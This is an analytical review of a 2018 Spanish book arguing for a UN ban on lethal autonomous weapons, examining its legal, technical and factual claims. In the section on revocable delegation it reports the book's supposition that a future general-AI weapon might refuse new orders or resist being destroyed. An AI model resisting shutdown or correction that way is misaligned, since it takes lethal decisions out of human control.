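# "Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas" (2018), by Roser Martínez Quirante and Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez

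## The book, its authors and the weapons it describes

Lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) select and attack targets, including people, without meaningful human control. In *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas*, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez (2018) argue that the United Nations should prohibit these weapons before engineers perfect them. Ediciones Trea, in Gijón, Spain, published the essay in September 2018 with the subtitle *Un nuevo reto para Naciones Unidas* ("a new challenge for the United Nations"). Noel Sharkey, then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), wrote the foreword. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez are jointly credited with the introduction and first chapter. Rodríguez Álvarez wrote the second chapter, on technology and society, and Martínez Quirante wrote the third, on law, which is followed by an epilogue.

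Both authors belonged to ICRAC, a group of academics that helped to launch the international campaign against "killer robots" in 2013, so the book is a work of campaigning as well as scholarship, not a neutral survey. Their academic background was in law and security. They thank Manuel Ballbé, a law professor who founded a school of prevention and security studies at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, and count themselves among his disciples. Martínez had already published a book on American and European approaches to guns, and Rodríguez one on technology and society. This background shows in the book, where they write confidently about regulation but rely on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, newspaper reports and the physicist Max Tegmark's popular writing for technical matters.

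### The legal vocabulary

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians (distinction), to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and to take every feasible step beforehand to verify the target and spare bystanders (precaution). Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons for legality. In his foreword, Sharkey doubts that such a review could establish the legality of a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict.

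The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. States have held their talks on autonomous weapons under this treaty. Its five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and the explosive remnants of war. Campaigners value the laser protocol because states agreed on it before the weapon had spread. The treaty has no mechanism for checking compliance.

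The Martens clause first appeared in the preamble of a Hague convention of 1899. In cases no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of the laws of humanity and the demands of public conscience. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would breach both standards and that states should therefore ban them in advance. In the chapter he wrote alone, Rodríguez Álvarez is more cautious than his allies. He notes that courts have considered the clause but none has drawn a new and independent right from it, so he takes it as a general statement of humanitarian principle and a guide to interpreting other rules.

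Meaningful human control is a newer and looser idea. The British organisation Article 36, which takes its name from the rule on weapons reviews, coined the phrase. Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, trace it to two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding or awareness, is not in control in any substantive sense. A government can therefore truthfully report that a human was in the loop even when that person had no meaningful control. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez want control both before an attack, through legal and technical protocols that the system cannot ignore, and during it, through a human operator.

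### From machine learning to weapons

The technical account opens with encyclopaedia definitions and a brief history that contains small errors, such as dating the Turing test to 1952 instead of 1950. The argument itself begins with machine learning, which Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez describe as a statistical process in which a program derives a rule from a large body of data to explain that data or predict new data. Any prejudice in the data passes into the rule. They cite credit-scoring algorithms that can mark down minorities and the antisemitic audience categories that appeared in Facebook's advertising system. If such a program has the power to select and kill people, its prejudices become lethal. They add that the delegation of lethal power must be free of any kind of uncertainty.

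The argument is decent, but its premise is too strong. No pilot or artillery officer acts free of uncertainty, and the authors give no reason for holding machines to a standard that people fail. A weaker premise would have been enough, for instance that somebody must be able to notice when the system is wrong and stop it. Their evidence of bias comes from banking, advertising and language, and includes no military cases. The argument also applies only to weapons that learn. An older missile that homes in on a radar transmitter has no training data from which it could inherit prejudice.

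Their argument about perception is stronger. A machine has to break a scene into separate objects, and the same object looks different when the angle, the light or the background changes. War changes all of these at once, and the authors conclude that shifting conditions make LAWS less reliable. They also write that machine perception can already far exceed human perception, which is why armies want it. Their example is Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon to analyse images. Both claims can be true, since a program may work very well on clear images but fail easily on unfamiliar ones, but the authors don't explain this.

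Maven is also an example of dual use, meaning that the same methods serve civilian and military ends. In his own chapter, Rodríguez therefore proposes that companies working on military projects should tell users whether their data went into the algorithms and ask for their explicit consent, even if the finished technology no longer contains the original data. He thinks this could make military contracts less attractive to the companies.

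The book then turns from narrow AI, which performs one limited task, to general AI, which the authors also call strong AI. General AI would perform any cognitive task a human can, and it might improve itself repeatedly in what the mathematician Irving Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965. The authors consider this highly improbable in the short and medium term but insist on preparing for it.

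Bias and poor perception are faults of machines that are not good enough for the job, while the worry about general AI concerns machines capable enough to pursue their own purposes. Engineers could fix the faults of narrow AI without removing that danger, and a ban on general AI in weapons would not stop a turret from mistaking a farmer for a soldier.

### Three names and three marks

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez use three abbreviations for the weapons. They use autonomous weapons systems (AWS) for merely defensive systems, such as missile shields. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can identify and eliminate military targets, including people, without meaningful human control. Lethal independent weapons systems (LIWS) is their own term for future LAWS that run on general AI. They expect these weapons to be independent of the human control first exercised over them, which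 they call a legal and ethical challenge as well as a technological one. They write that continuing to call such weapons "autonomous" would play down the gravity of the threat.

The definition of LIWS changes in the first chapter, where the term covers technology with strong AI *or* without meaningful human control. The "or" undoes the distinction between LIWS and LAWS, because the book defined LAWS one page earlier by the lack of meaningful human control.

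An independent weapon, they propose, has three basic characteristics:

- It moves through its surroundings to places that it chooses for itself.
- It selects targets and fires on them, which involves identifying them, sorting them, ranking them and picking the right weapon.
- It creates or changes its own goals, using what it observes and what it learns from other systems.

The list has no footnote, but it closely follows three indices that Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, built for a database of existing weapons. Roff and Moyes call them self-mobility, self-direction and self-determination, and the abilities under each heading match the Spanish list almost item by item. One item, *autocompromiso* or "self-commitment", is probably a mistranslation of "engagement", meaning attacking a target. Each index has a maximum of 1.0 and shows trends and relative differences,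 and a weapon can score high on one and zero on another.

Martínez and Rodríguez turned this measuring scale into a definition, which makes two of their claims hard to reconcile. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports that most "smart" weapons in Roff's database have high self-mobility and self-direction, while few if any have self-determination. If a weapon must have all three to count as independent, almost none existed in 2018, but if it only has to select a target and fire, such weapons had existed for decades. Martínez and Rodríguez need the stricter definition to claim that there is still time to act, and the looser one to claim that the killing has begun.

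### The weapons and the counts

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez list weapons from eight countries. Phalanx, a US Navy air-defence gun, can repel attacks in automatic mode. Israel's Harpy is an anti-radiation weapon, meaning it seeks out radars. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a gun turret, can identify, track and destroy a distant target without an operator, although its maker, Dodaam Systems, has said it will require a person to authorise live fire. In an American test, three F/A-18 fighters released a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, which made decisions collectively, adapted their formation in flight and repaired it themselves.

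The book lists systems with different capabilities. Phalanx and Harpy can carry out an attack. Perdix demonstrated coordination in flight, and the account of the test mentions neither a target nor a weapon. The list also includes BigDog, a four-legged load carrier, and Igorek, a four-metre Russian walking machine. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez call Igorek a killer robot, but report in the same footnote that humans control it.

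The book's counts of autonomous weapons systems call for even more caution, because the footnotes for all of them lead back to Roff. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez write that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counted about 130 systems in a 2018 census, that other counts come close to 300, and that a census by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, gives 256.

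The figure of 256 is real, but it counts the weapons in which Roff looked for automation, not autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes describe a dataset of deployed weapons systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries, with a code for each automated capacity, including plain homing and navigation. Conn puts the same database at 284 systems, which is very probably the "close to 300", so one database has become two separate counts of autonomous weapons.

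The ICRC does not appear to have published a census that gives the figure of 130. Conn mentions that the ICRC had asked for more data on deployed systems and that Roff took up the request, which may be why the ICRC was credited with a figure. Martínez and Rodríguez partly concede the looseness of the figures, which include semi-autonomous systems such as the Patriot missile and the Reaper drone. People supervise these systems at key stages.

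### The bus in Dhahyan

In the introduction, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez make their boldest factual claim, that LAWS without meaningful human control exist and are already making dramatic errors. Their one example is the strike of 9 August 2018 on a bus full of children in Yemen. They attribute it to the SAQR1, a Saudi drone that can carry missiles and laser-guided bombs, which they call a true LAWS.

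The investigations do not support them. Human Rights Watch (2018) interviewed 14 witnesses, including nine children, and concluded that a Saudi-led coalition airstrike hit the market in Dhahyan, within a few metres of the parked bus, and killed at least 26 children. Photographs show fragments of a 500-pound Mk-82 bomb with a laser-guidance kit. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that the fragments came from the site, but the damage fits a bomb of that kind. Bellingcat's open-source investigation, *SAA10009* (2019), points to the same munition, the GBU-12 Paveway II, and to coalition images that appear to show the coalition targeting the bus. UN News' *Yemen bus attack just the latest outrage against civilians* also reports an aerial bombardment by the coalition, citing the UN human rights office and UNICEF.

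Human Rights Watch mentions neither a drone nor an autonomous weapon. It does not name the aircraft, so it could have been a drone, but that would not support the claim. Coalition officials said they had intelligence that a Houthi leader was on the bus, and on 1 September they admitted "mistakes" and promised to hold those responsible to account. People chose that target. Laser guidance only steers a bomb to a point that has already been chosen.

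Smaller details are wrong too. The children were on an outing organised by a local mosque to visit the graves of men killed in the fighting, not on their way to a UNICEF summer camp. The authors credit the United Nations with calling the strike a war crime, but in these sources it was Human Rights Watch that found an "apparent war crime". It published that finding on 2 September, and the authors were still consulting web pages on the 7th. Blaming a machine for Dhahyan is an especially awkward mistake for this book, because it moves responsibility away from the officers who ordered the strike, and the loss of human responsibility is one of the things the authors fear most from autonomous weapons.

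The claim about the Saudi drone also conflicts with the first chapter. There, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez write that every system developed so far depends, "or should depend", on human supervision or prior human judgement in at least one critical phase, and they call for a treaty before fully autonomous weapons become technically possible. Both positions could be true if the supervision were a formality, like the thoughtless press of a button that Roff and Moyes describe, but they never argue this about the Saudi drone. The phrase "or should depend" also blurs whether they are describing how these systems work or how they ought to work. The Harpy, mentioned in their footnotes, would have been a better example, since Conn reports that participants at the CCW meetings cited it as one of the two or three deployed weapons that appeared to be autonomous.

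### Defensive and lethal

The division between defensive AWS and lethal LAWS does not match the Red Cross definition, either as it stood in 2018 or since. UNA-UK (2018), a British association that supports the United Nations, quoted that definition a month before the book came out. It covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. According to the ICRC (2022) position paper, a person activates the weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised "target profile". The definition does not depend on whether the strike is defensive or offensive. Conn (2025) explicitly defines these weapons by the autonomy in their design, regardless of munition, delivery system or purpose. By that criterion, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, and so is a missile shield that fires without human intervention.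 The US Defense Department's definition gives the same result, since it includes systems that a human supervises and can override.

Sentry guns show why purpose is a poor way to classify these weapons. The Turkish turret on the authors' list has a defensive job, guarding the Syrian border, but it can still kill people. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez seem to know that their distinction doesn't work. A few pages after making it, they dismiss states' claims of defence as a subterfuge for building lethal systems. By then they have also used "AWS" for weapons under remote human control, and a long footnote applies the term to the X-47B, an uncrewed combat aircraft.

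The underlying intuition that shooting at a missile differs from shooting at a person is sound, and Red Cross policy now applies it as a rule about targets. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. Under these rules, a predictable missile shield would be restricted, while a border turret that fires on people by itself would be illegal, even if its owner intended it only for defence.

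### Autonomous targeting in 2025 and 2026

In that paper, from June 2026, the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast, but it names no models or incidents. Juan Manuel Rodríguez, an international lawyer at the University of Extremadura (not the Rodríguez who co-wrote the book), is a little more specific in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad de los Estados* (2025). He describes the war in Ukraine as a large testing ground for military AI, though he finds no proof so far that the technology has substantially altered how armed conflicts unfold. He also cites Israel's use of AI in Gaza since 2023 to recommend targets for drone attack.

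The Gaza case differs from the rest because the software recommends a target and people carry out the attack. The software therefore supports a decision and falls outside the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. It could still fail the test of meaningful human control if the person who approves the recommendation does no more than press the button. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez sort weapons by what the machine can do and pay less attention to what the human has stopped doing, so their categories have no obvious place for this software.

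None of this required general AI. A weapon with a sensor, a stored profile and the ability to fire meets the Red Cross (ICRC) definition. In a mapping study a year before the book, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) sorted existing systems into air defence, active protection, robotic sentries, guided munitions and loitering weapons, and described autonomy in weapons as already a reality. The ICRC had told governments much the same in April 2016, when Fortune (2016) quoted its warning that weapons with autonomy in their critical functions "already exist". In the 2026 paper, AI makes these weapons harder to predict, especially when it does not always respond in the same way to the same input.

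Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez could have drawn this conclusion from their own book. They borrow a four-part classification of AI and place LAWS among the systems that act like humans, which they describe as needing only limited intelligence. They put the systems they link to runaway self-improvement in a different class. They also cite an engineer's warning not to confuse independent thinking, which no machine had achieved, with independent decision-making. A weapon needs only independent decision-making to kill someone whom no person has chosen.

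## The legal case: dignity, responsibility and delegated power

In the third chapter, Martínez Quirante asks whether a state may hand a machine the decision to kill. Her background is in administrative law, which governs how public bodies acquire, use and share their powers, and she treats killing on the state's behalf as one of those powers. She does not clearly separate her arguments, but they rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and accept the rest.

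### Dignity

Martínez Quirante argues that a state may take a life only if the killing is not arbitrary, which requires an informed decision and human judgement, because only a person can grasp what a life is worth and what its loss means. A machine treats a person as an object or, worse, as bytes. She concludes that killing by LAWS is never legitimate, and that states should ban it under the principle of dignity and under *ius cogens*, the small set of norms from which no state may depart. She takes a Kantian version of this argument from the jurist Christof Heyns, who holds that someone about to be killed by a machine cannot appeal to the executioner's humanity.

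Her definition of the right to life comes from *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, testimony that the philosopher Patrick Lin gave to the CCW's meeting of experts in April 2015. Lin (2015) described a right not to be killed "arbitrarily, unaccountably, or otherwise inhumanely". The Spanish version changes "unaccountably" to "inexplicably" and adds killing "as collateral damage", which Lin did not list. The rule of proportionality tolerates some civilian deaths, so a right never to die as collateral damage would outlaw a great deal of bombing, whether a human or a machine aims the bomb.

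The appeal to the executioner's humanity is also too broad. It would count against ordinary artillery, since a soldier under shellfire cannot appeal to a gunner twenty kilometres away. Lin makes a similar objection that nobody expects a guided missile or a war dog to show respect, and that few soldiers think about the enemy's moral worth each time they pull the trigger. A defender of the book could answer that a person at least chose the gunner's target. That is a good answer, but it makes the argument about who selects targets, and what the machine understands no longer matters.

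### The hijacked airliner

Martínez Quirante turns to Germany for legal authority, again through Lin. The German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft threatened to fly into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The Act let the defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Six people who often flew challenged the law. They were four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

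The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void on two grounds. The first, which the book leaves out, concerned competence. The German constitution lets the armed forces help in a disaster, but not with military weapons. The second was dignity. A state must not treat a person as a mere object, and the judges held that it would do this to the passengers and crew, who could neither escape nor influence events, and whose deaths would be used to save others. It made no difference that they would probably die within minutes anyway. The judges also doubted that a minister could know enough at the time, since cabin crew had told them that the situation on board can change in seconds and communication with the ground is error-prone.

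By contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court found that shooting down the hijackers respects their dignity, because it holds them responsible for what they chose to do. They can prevent it at any moment by turning away or landing.

Enemy soldiers in combat are more like the hijackers than the passengers. Lin admits that the parallel "might not be obvious", since autonomous weapons are not about sacrificing innocent people, and says only that similar arguments "perhaps could be made". Martínez Quirante omits this doubt and writes that the court emphatically ruled out treating people as LAWS do. But the judges limited their reasoning to operations outside a state of war, and the case involved no autonomous weapons. They condemned an order that a minister would have given personally, which is a problem for an argument that relies on human judgement to keep a killing from being arbitrary.

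Neither writer picks up a useful point in the ruling, which is that the judges accepted force against attackers partly because attackers can call off the attack. A warning shot, for example, gives an innocent pilot the chance to show that he means no harm. A sleeping conscript gets no such chance, and the law of war still allows the enemy to kill him, so soldiers are not quite like hijackers. But humanitarian law protects a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon that fires on a stored profile may be unable to detect that a man is trying to surrender. Martínez Quirante lists surrender elsewhere in the chapter, among the circumstances that LAWS would have to recognise. If she had connected surrender to the German case, the ruling would have applied to combatants much better than it does through the remark about bytes.

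### Intuition, and the robot without fear

Martínez Quirante observes that lawmakers never mention intuition when they give officials discretion, perhaps because they have always assumed that officials would be human. The definitions she collects from psychology and management research agree that intuition is fast, automatic and unconscious, draws on experience and emotion, and leaves room for creativity. She adds, quoting Giacomo Rizzolatti, the neuroscientist who discovered mirror neurons, that robots can imitate but not feel. She concludes that because the use of force against people calls for intuition, the state cannot entrust it to a machine.

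Much of her list would also describe a trained neural network, which is fast, draws on past examples and reaches its results by steps that nobody can easily follow. That leaves emotion as the main difference, and the authorities she cites give little support for relying on it. She reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warns people against always trusting their intuition. She also quotes a 1992 judgment of the Spanish Supreme Court that requires officials to base discretionary decisions on proven facts, assessed through prior reports, and a hunch would not meet that requirement either.

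Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has worked with US Army funding, thinks soldiers commit crimes partly out of fear and anger, which designers can leave out of a robot. He argues that a robot also has no need to protect itself, so it never has to shoot before identifying its target. It could carry better sensors than a soldier has, including seismic detectors and radar that penetrates walls. Designers may also be able to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of bending new information to fit a story one already believes. Arkin does not require a robot to be perfect, only to behave better than the soldiers it replaces.

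Martínez Quirante quotes a version of this case and accepts its advantages as real. She adds a financial one, since the Pentagon estimates that a soldier in Afghanistan costs 850,000 dollars a year, against 230,000 for a TALON robot. She concedes too much, because Arkin is describing what engineers might eventually build. Sharkey objects in the foreword to her book that nobody knows how to build a weapon that complies with humanitarian law.

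She answers that soldiers in the trenches of the First World War arranged truces without orders, and that people of every rank have refused to press a button that would have escalated a conflict. These are fair examples, but anger and panic have also led to massacres, and she doesn't try to work out which effect is larger.

She then argues that states should prohibit autonomous weapons for ethical and legal reasons even if they gave better results on a cost-benefit calculation or came to behave as humans do. Human Rights Watch also argues that weapons that adequately protected human life would still be unable to respect human dignity. The German ruling is more helpful here, because the judges refused to let the lives saved on the ground justify killing the passengers. But that principle only applies once somebody has shown that killing by machine violates dignity, which is the point in dispute.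 If Arkin turned out to be right, following the principle would also mean that some civilians would die who could have lived, and the book does not discuss them.

Nearly thirty pages later, Martínez Quirante relaxes this position. She writes that states could permit research into "artificial intelligence with humanity", under preventive supervision, if autonomous machines could take on human values, imitate human thought and discriminate between targets. She allows only the research, but it is hard to see the point of researching a weapon that must stay illegal however humanely it behaves.

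### Two readings of the Martens clause

Martínez Quirante also cites the jurist Daniele Amoroso, who finds the idea of a machine with power over life and death "intuitively repugnant". Lin had warned the CCW that, unless the concepts are made more precise, appeals to dignity amount to a "yuck" factor, which people once felt about organ transplants and blood transfusions. If repugnance has any legal standing, it comes from the Martens clause's reference to public conscience, and the two authors differ on this clause.

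Rodríguez Álvarez reads the Martens Clause modestly, as a general statement of principle. He bases this reading on eight court decisions, from a Norwegian judgment of 1946 against a Gestapo official to a German one of 2004, and adds that no single interpretation has won acceptance. Following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, he also considers public conscience too ambiguous and malleable to settle the matter.

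He may be a little too dismissive. His account of the text stops at the Hague conventions of 1907, but an ICRC blog post (2017) lists later versions in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and in the first article of the 1977 protocol. States have therefore repeated the clause in the body of major treaties, which gives it more weight than a phrase in a preamble, though they still have not said what humanity forbids.

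Martínez Quirante writes that fear of a dystopian future seems a legitimate reason for a ban, but that to defend this position people must first strengthen the notion of dignity and the Martens clause. Her sentence closely follows Lin's conclusion. The important difference is that Lin wanted to clarify these ideas to find out whether they could support a ban at all, whereas Martínez Quirante has already chosen the ban and wants the ideas strengthened to support it.

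Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante do not strictly contradict each other, since he describes the clause as courts have left it and she describes what she would like it to become. But she does not explain how anyone would strengthen it, whether through a court, a new treaty or further campaigning. The epilogue, which both signed, makes this worse by drawing on *Heed the Call*, the August 2018 report in which Human Rights Watch uses the clause to argue for a ban. Rodríguez Álvarez had rejected this use of the clause some fifty pages earlier. The evidence is also a problem, because Human Rights Watch looks for the public conscience in the opinions of the public and of governments, which Lin points out can be uninformed or unethical.

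### Who answers for the machine

Rodríguez Álvarez's argument is stronger when he draws on the Nuremberg trials, which made individuals criminally responsible for war crimes. He argues that when civilians die, it must be possible to hold some person responsible, and that autonomous weapons undermine this.

Martínez Quirante develops the point by quoting at length from *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report. A weapon cannot form criminal intent, international courts have no jurisdiction over it, and nobody can punish it. The people around it would probably be guilty only if they specifically meant to use it to break the law. In the United States, victims who sued for damages would face the immunity of the armed forces and their contractors, and would struggle to prove that the weapon was defective. Everyone involved, from the minister to the programmer, could claim that the machine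 made the decision.

Some lawyers have considered making the robot itself liable. Ying Hu of Yale suggests that criminal liability for robots and their creators could sometimes be useful, for example by helping to identify the people at fault. Martínez Quirante prefers the view of the Spanish jurist Quintero Olivares, whose article she calls indispensable. He firmly rejects criminal responsibility for robots but adds that what a machine does still has legal relevance.

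In her view, responsibility must fall on the people who know, or ought to know, that they are creating or transferring a fully autonomous lethal system, and on the public authority that promotes or acquires it. She rejects superior orders as an excuse and quotes the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that men, not abstract entities, commit crimes. She would go further and treat the research itself as evidence of a conspiracy.

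This answer weakens the argument for a ban. If legislators can make developers and officials answer for the weapon, they can fix the gap in existing law without banning the weapon. Lin raised this possibility in 2015, when he asked whether a state could simply assign a responsible party in advance. He conceded that this might be unfair to that party. The book's worry is persuasive here, because a programmer who took every reasonable precaution, and whose machine then killed people in a way nobody could have foreseen, neither intended the deaths nor carelessly risked them.

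The responsibility gap is therefore widest for machines that learn and behave unpredictably, and much narrower for simple ones. If a commander knows what profile a simple weapon fires on, and sends it over a market where he knows civilians fit that profile, he has in effect chosen to kill them.

### A power that nobody can take back

The book's most distinctive argument comes from Martínez Quirante's own field. An authority that delegates a power must be able to revoke it. She cites article 9 of Spain's Law 40/2015, which governs the public sector, and the related *avocación*, which lets a superior take back a particular case. A state that lets a weapon decide whom to kill has delegated a power, but an AI superior to humans might refuse to give that power up. It might reject a new order, or an instinct for survival might stop it from destroying itself. She concludes that no authority may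 lawfully grant such a power.

The statute fits autonomous weapons badly. Article 9, in the consolidated text from the BOE (2015), Spain's official gazette, lets public bodies delegate only to other public bodies or entities. A missile is neither, so it cannot receive a delegation under this law, and there would be none to revoke. If a court stretched the rules to cover a machine, the ministry would legally have taken the decision to kill, because the same article treats a delegate's decision as the delegating body's own. That would not make any individual guilty of a crime, but it would close the responsibility gap for the state.

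She makes a parallel claim about the United States. The federal government can pre-empt the states, meaning it can displace their law with its own, but she argues that it could not reclaim power from a disobedient weapon, so designing one would violate the Constitution. However, pre-emption settles conflicts between levels of government, so it does not apply to weapons.

A more serious limit is that only a machine with aims of its own can refuse an order, so the argument covers the book's future LIWS but no weapon that existed in 2018. Roboticists use "autonomy" in a much plainer sense. Arkin defines it as the ability to "designate and engage a target without additional human intervention" once somebody has assigned the task, and he expressly sets free will aside. A Harpy circling in search of a radar is autonomous in this sense but cannot rebel. In a footnote, Martínez Quirante herself mentions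 loitering munitions on show in Paris and Abu Dhabi in 2018 that could find and destroy targets independently, "still without general artificial intelligence". Such a weapon may be impossible to recall after launch, but the same is true of a bullet.

She had a stronger argument available. The American law professors Cary Coglianese and David Lehr accept the use of algorithms in government as long as people can reject a rule that the machine has chosen, change its specifications or disconnect it. They write that the likely objection is that humans might be unable to exercise meaningful control in high-speed settings. That objection applies even to an air-defence gun that follows its instructions perfectly, because an operator with two seconds to react has the formal power to revoke its authority but cannot use it in practice.

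Another footnote in the chapter notes that, under European Union law, EU institutions may delegate technical discretion but not political discretion. This suggests an even broader argument. If the choice of whom to kill is political, a state should not delegate it to any machine, however closely the machine follows instructions. Martínez Quirante comes close to this when she explains that judges cannot fully review a discretionary decision, so a state that gave this discretion to LAWS would be giving them unchecked power. But she then ties the point to general AI again, which leaves out simpler weapons.

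She also writes that states may develop autonomous systems if their purpose is defensive and the authority can revoke the powers it has given them. Revocability is a sensible engineering requirement, and it supports regulating weapons that can meet it.

### Secrecy and authoritarian rule

More than half of the chapter is about the state that would own the weapons. Martínez Quirante takes the phrase "algorithmic state of exception" from the scholar Dan McQuillan. In an ordinary state of exception, such as martial law, a government suspends normal rights. McQuillan argues that mass surveillance and automated analysis are changing how governments rule and damaging civil society. Martínez Quirante's examples are the American surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed and Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. She predicts that the companies that hold the data will supply it to LAWS and may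 end up controlling the decision to kill.

She argues that secrecy makes abuse harder to stop. Governments often award military research without open competition and classify it, which keeps it outside freedom-of-information law. Her best example is Google's work on Project Maven. In a September 2017 email, a senior Google scientist urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when publicising the deal. Thousands of people signed a letter of protest, some employees resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

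Her statistics are less reliable. She writes, without a footnote, that 80 per cent of American research and development is for military programmes. This cannot be right, since the federal government, defence included, pays for well under half of the country's research.

Secrecy surrounds stealth aircraft, nuclear submarines and cyberweapons as well as autonomous weapons, so it is a reason for parliaments and courts to supervise all military research. Martínez Quirante needs a further reason to single out autonomous weapons, and she looks for one in Spanish history. In the nineteenth century, even in democratic periods, neither the government nor parliament could interfere in the army's budgets or its decisions to intervene. This was known as military autonomy, and she regards its abolition as the keystone of Spain's transition to democracy. She argues that if a democracy cannot tolerate an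 autonomous army, it can tolerate autonomous weapons even less. But the Spanish army was autonomous in the sense that civilians could not control it, while an autonomous weapon may be carrying out a civilian order without further human help.

Her point about witnesses is better. The Nazis built gas chambers, she writes, to kill as efficiently as possible with as few soldiers as possible watching, and she fears that robotic weapons could hide violence in a similar way. She also notes that the media concentrate on their own side's casualties, so a government that risks no soldiers has more freedom to act without its population. Remotely piloted drones already give governments some of this freedom, but their pilots can still refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and an autonomous weapon has no pilot. The danger comes from a machine that follows orders a person might have refused, so it doesn't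 require general AI or a machine that rebels. It would have given her a reason to worry about the weapons that her argument from delegation leaves out.

Martínez Quirante ends the chapter with guns, the subject of her earlier book. She expects a ban on civilian ownership of LAWS to be easy in countries such as Spain, where the state monopolises legitimate force, and harder in the United States, where citizens might claim a constitutional right to an armed autonomous drone. She takes some comfort from a Massachusetts federal judge's ruling in April 2018 that the Second Amendment does not protect AR-15 assault rifles, and she wants the courts to treat LAWS the same way.

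## The proposed prohibition and the UN talks since 2018

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez are certain that states should prohibit something, but what they want prohibited changes from chapter to chapter.

| Part of the book | What states should prohibit | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction (both authors) | LIWS, and any research that leads to them | Not stated |
| Second chapter (Rodríguez Álvarez) | Any weapon that uses AI | Nothing, until the ethics are settled |
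| Third chapter, on criminal law (Martínez Quirante) | Creating LAWS with strong AI for non-defensive purposes | Defensive work |
| Third chapter, on delegation (Martínez Quirante) | Developing autonomous weapons in general | Defensive systems that are revocable or under human control |
| Epilogue (both authors) | Research on and development of fully autonomous lethal systems | Autonomous weapons under human control, if they pass a legal review |

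The second chapter proposes by far the broadest prohibition. Rodríguez Álvarez writes that states should flatly rule out any weapon that uses AI and suspend the related research until all its ethical implications are clear. Taken literally, this would outlaw a missile that uses image recognition to avoid hitting a hospital ship. He doesn't say who would decide when the implications were clear. Five pages later he writes only that an absolute ban "must be a possibility", so he may not have meant the earlier sentence literally.

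The exception for defensive systems is hard to apply because Martínez Quirante also requires developers to have built in "the basic characteristics of humanity" and a system of preventive compliance. Her sentence leaves it unclear whether these conditions apply to every weapon or only to those under human control. If they apply to every weapon, the exception covers nothing, because no missile shield has algorithms with those characteristics.

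The epilogue fits the book as a whole best. Both authors signed it, and it agrees with their remark in the first chapter that what ultimately matters is whether a human has meaningful control over each phase of a lethal action. On this reading, states would ban lethal weapons that lack such control, ban research towards them, and regulate the rest. This would make the Harpy illegal but not the Reaper drone. Phalanx in automatic mode is hard to classify, because it is defensive and its crew can switch it off, but nobody approves each shot.

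### A treaty based on precaution

The epilogue makes seven proposals. States would define a fully autonomous lethal system and reaffirm that every weapon must respect humanitarian law and remain under sufficient human control. International agreements would prohibit research and development, require verification that nobody is experimenting, and require checks on human-controlled autonomous weapons under Article 36. National laws would restrict experiments in private laboratories, with administrative and criminal penalties, and require AI research centres to have inspectors and compliance officers. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez call voluntary measures totally insufficient.

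Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez base the proposed treaty on the precautionary principle, which lets a legislator act against a grave and uncertain risk before anyone has proved the harm. They argue that nobody can calculate the risks of a new technology from past frequencies, as an insurer would. This is reasonable for a weapon that does not yet exist. But Cass Sunstein, one of the jurists they cite on precaution, is among the principle's best-known critics. He argues that a strong version of it forbids every option, because doing nothing carries risks too. If Arkin is right that robots could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers, a ban also carries risks, and precaution alone cannot settle which risk should count for more.

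"Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas" reports that the campaign wants to prohibit both the use and the development of autonomous weapons, as states did with blinding lasers. In fact, the laser protocol prohibits use and transfer but not development, so it is a precedent for a much more modest treaty than the one the campaign wants. States have largely respected the protocol without inspectors. This suggests that a ban on use can work without verification when armies have little need of the weapon, but armies want autonomous weapons much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

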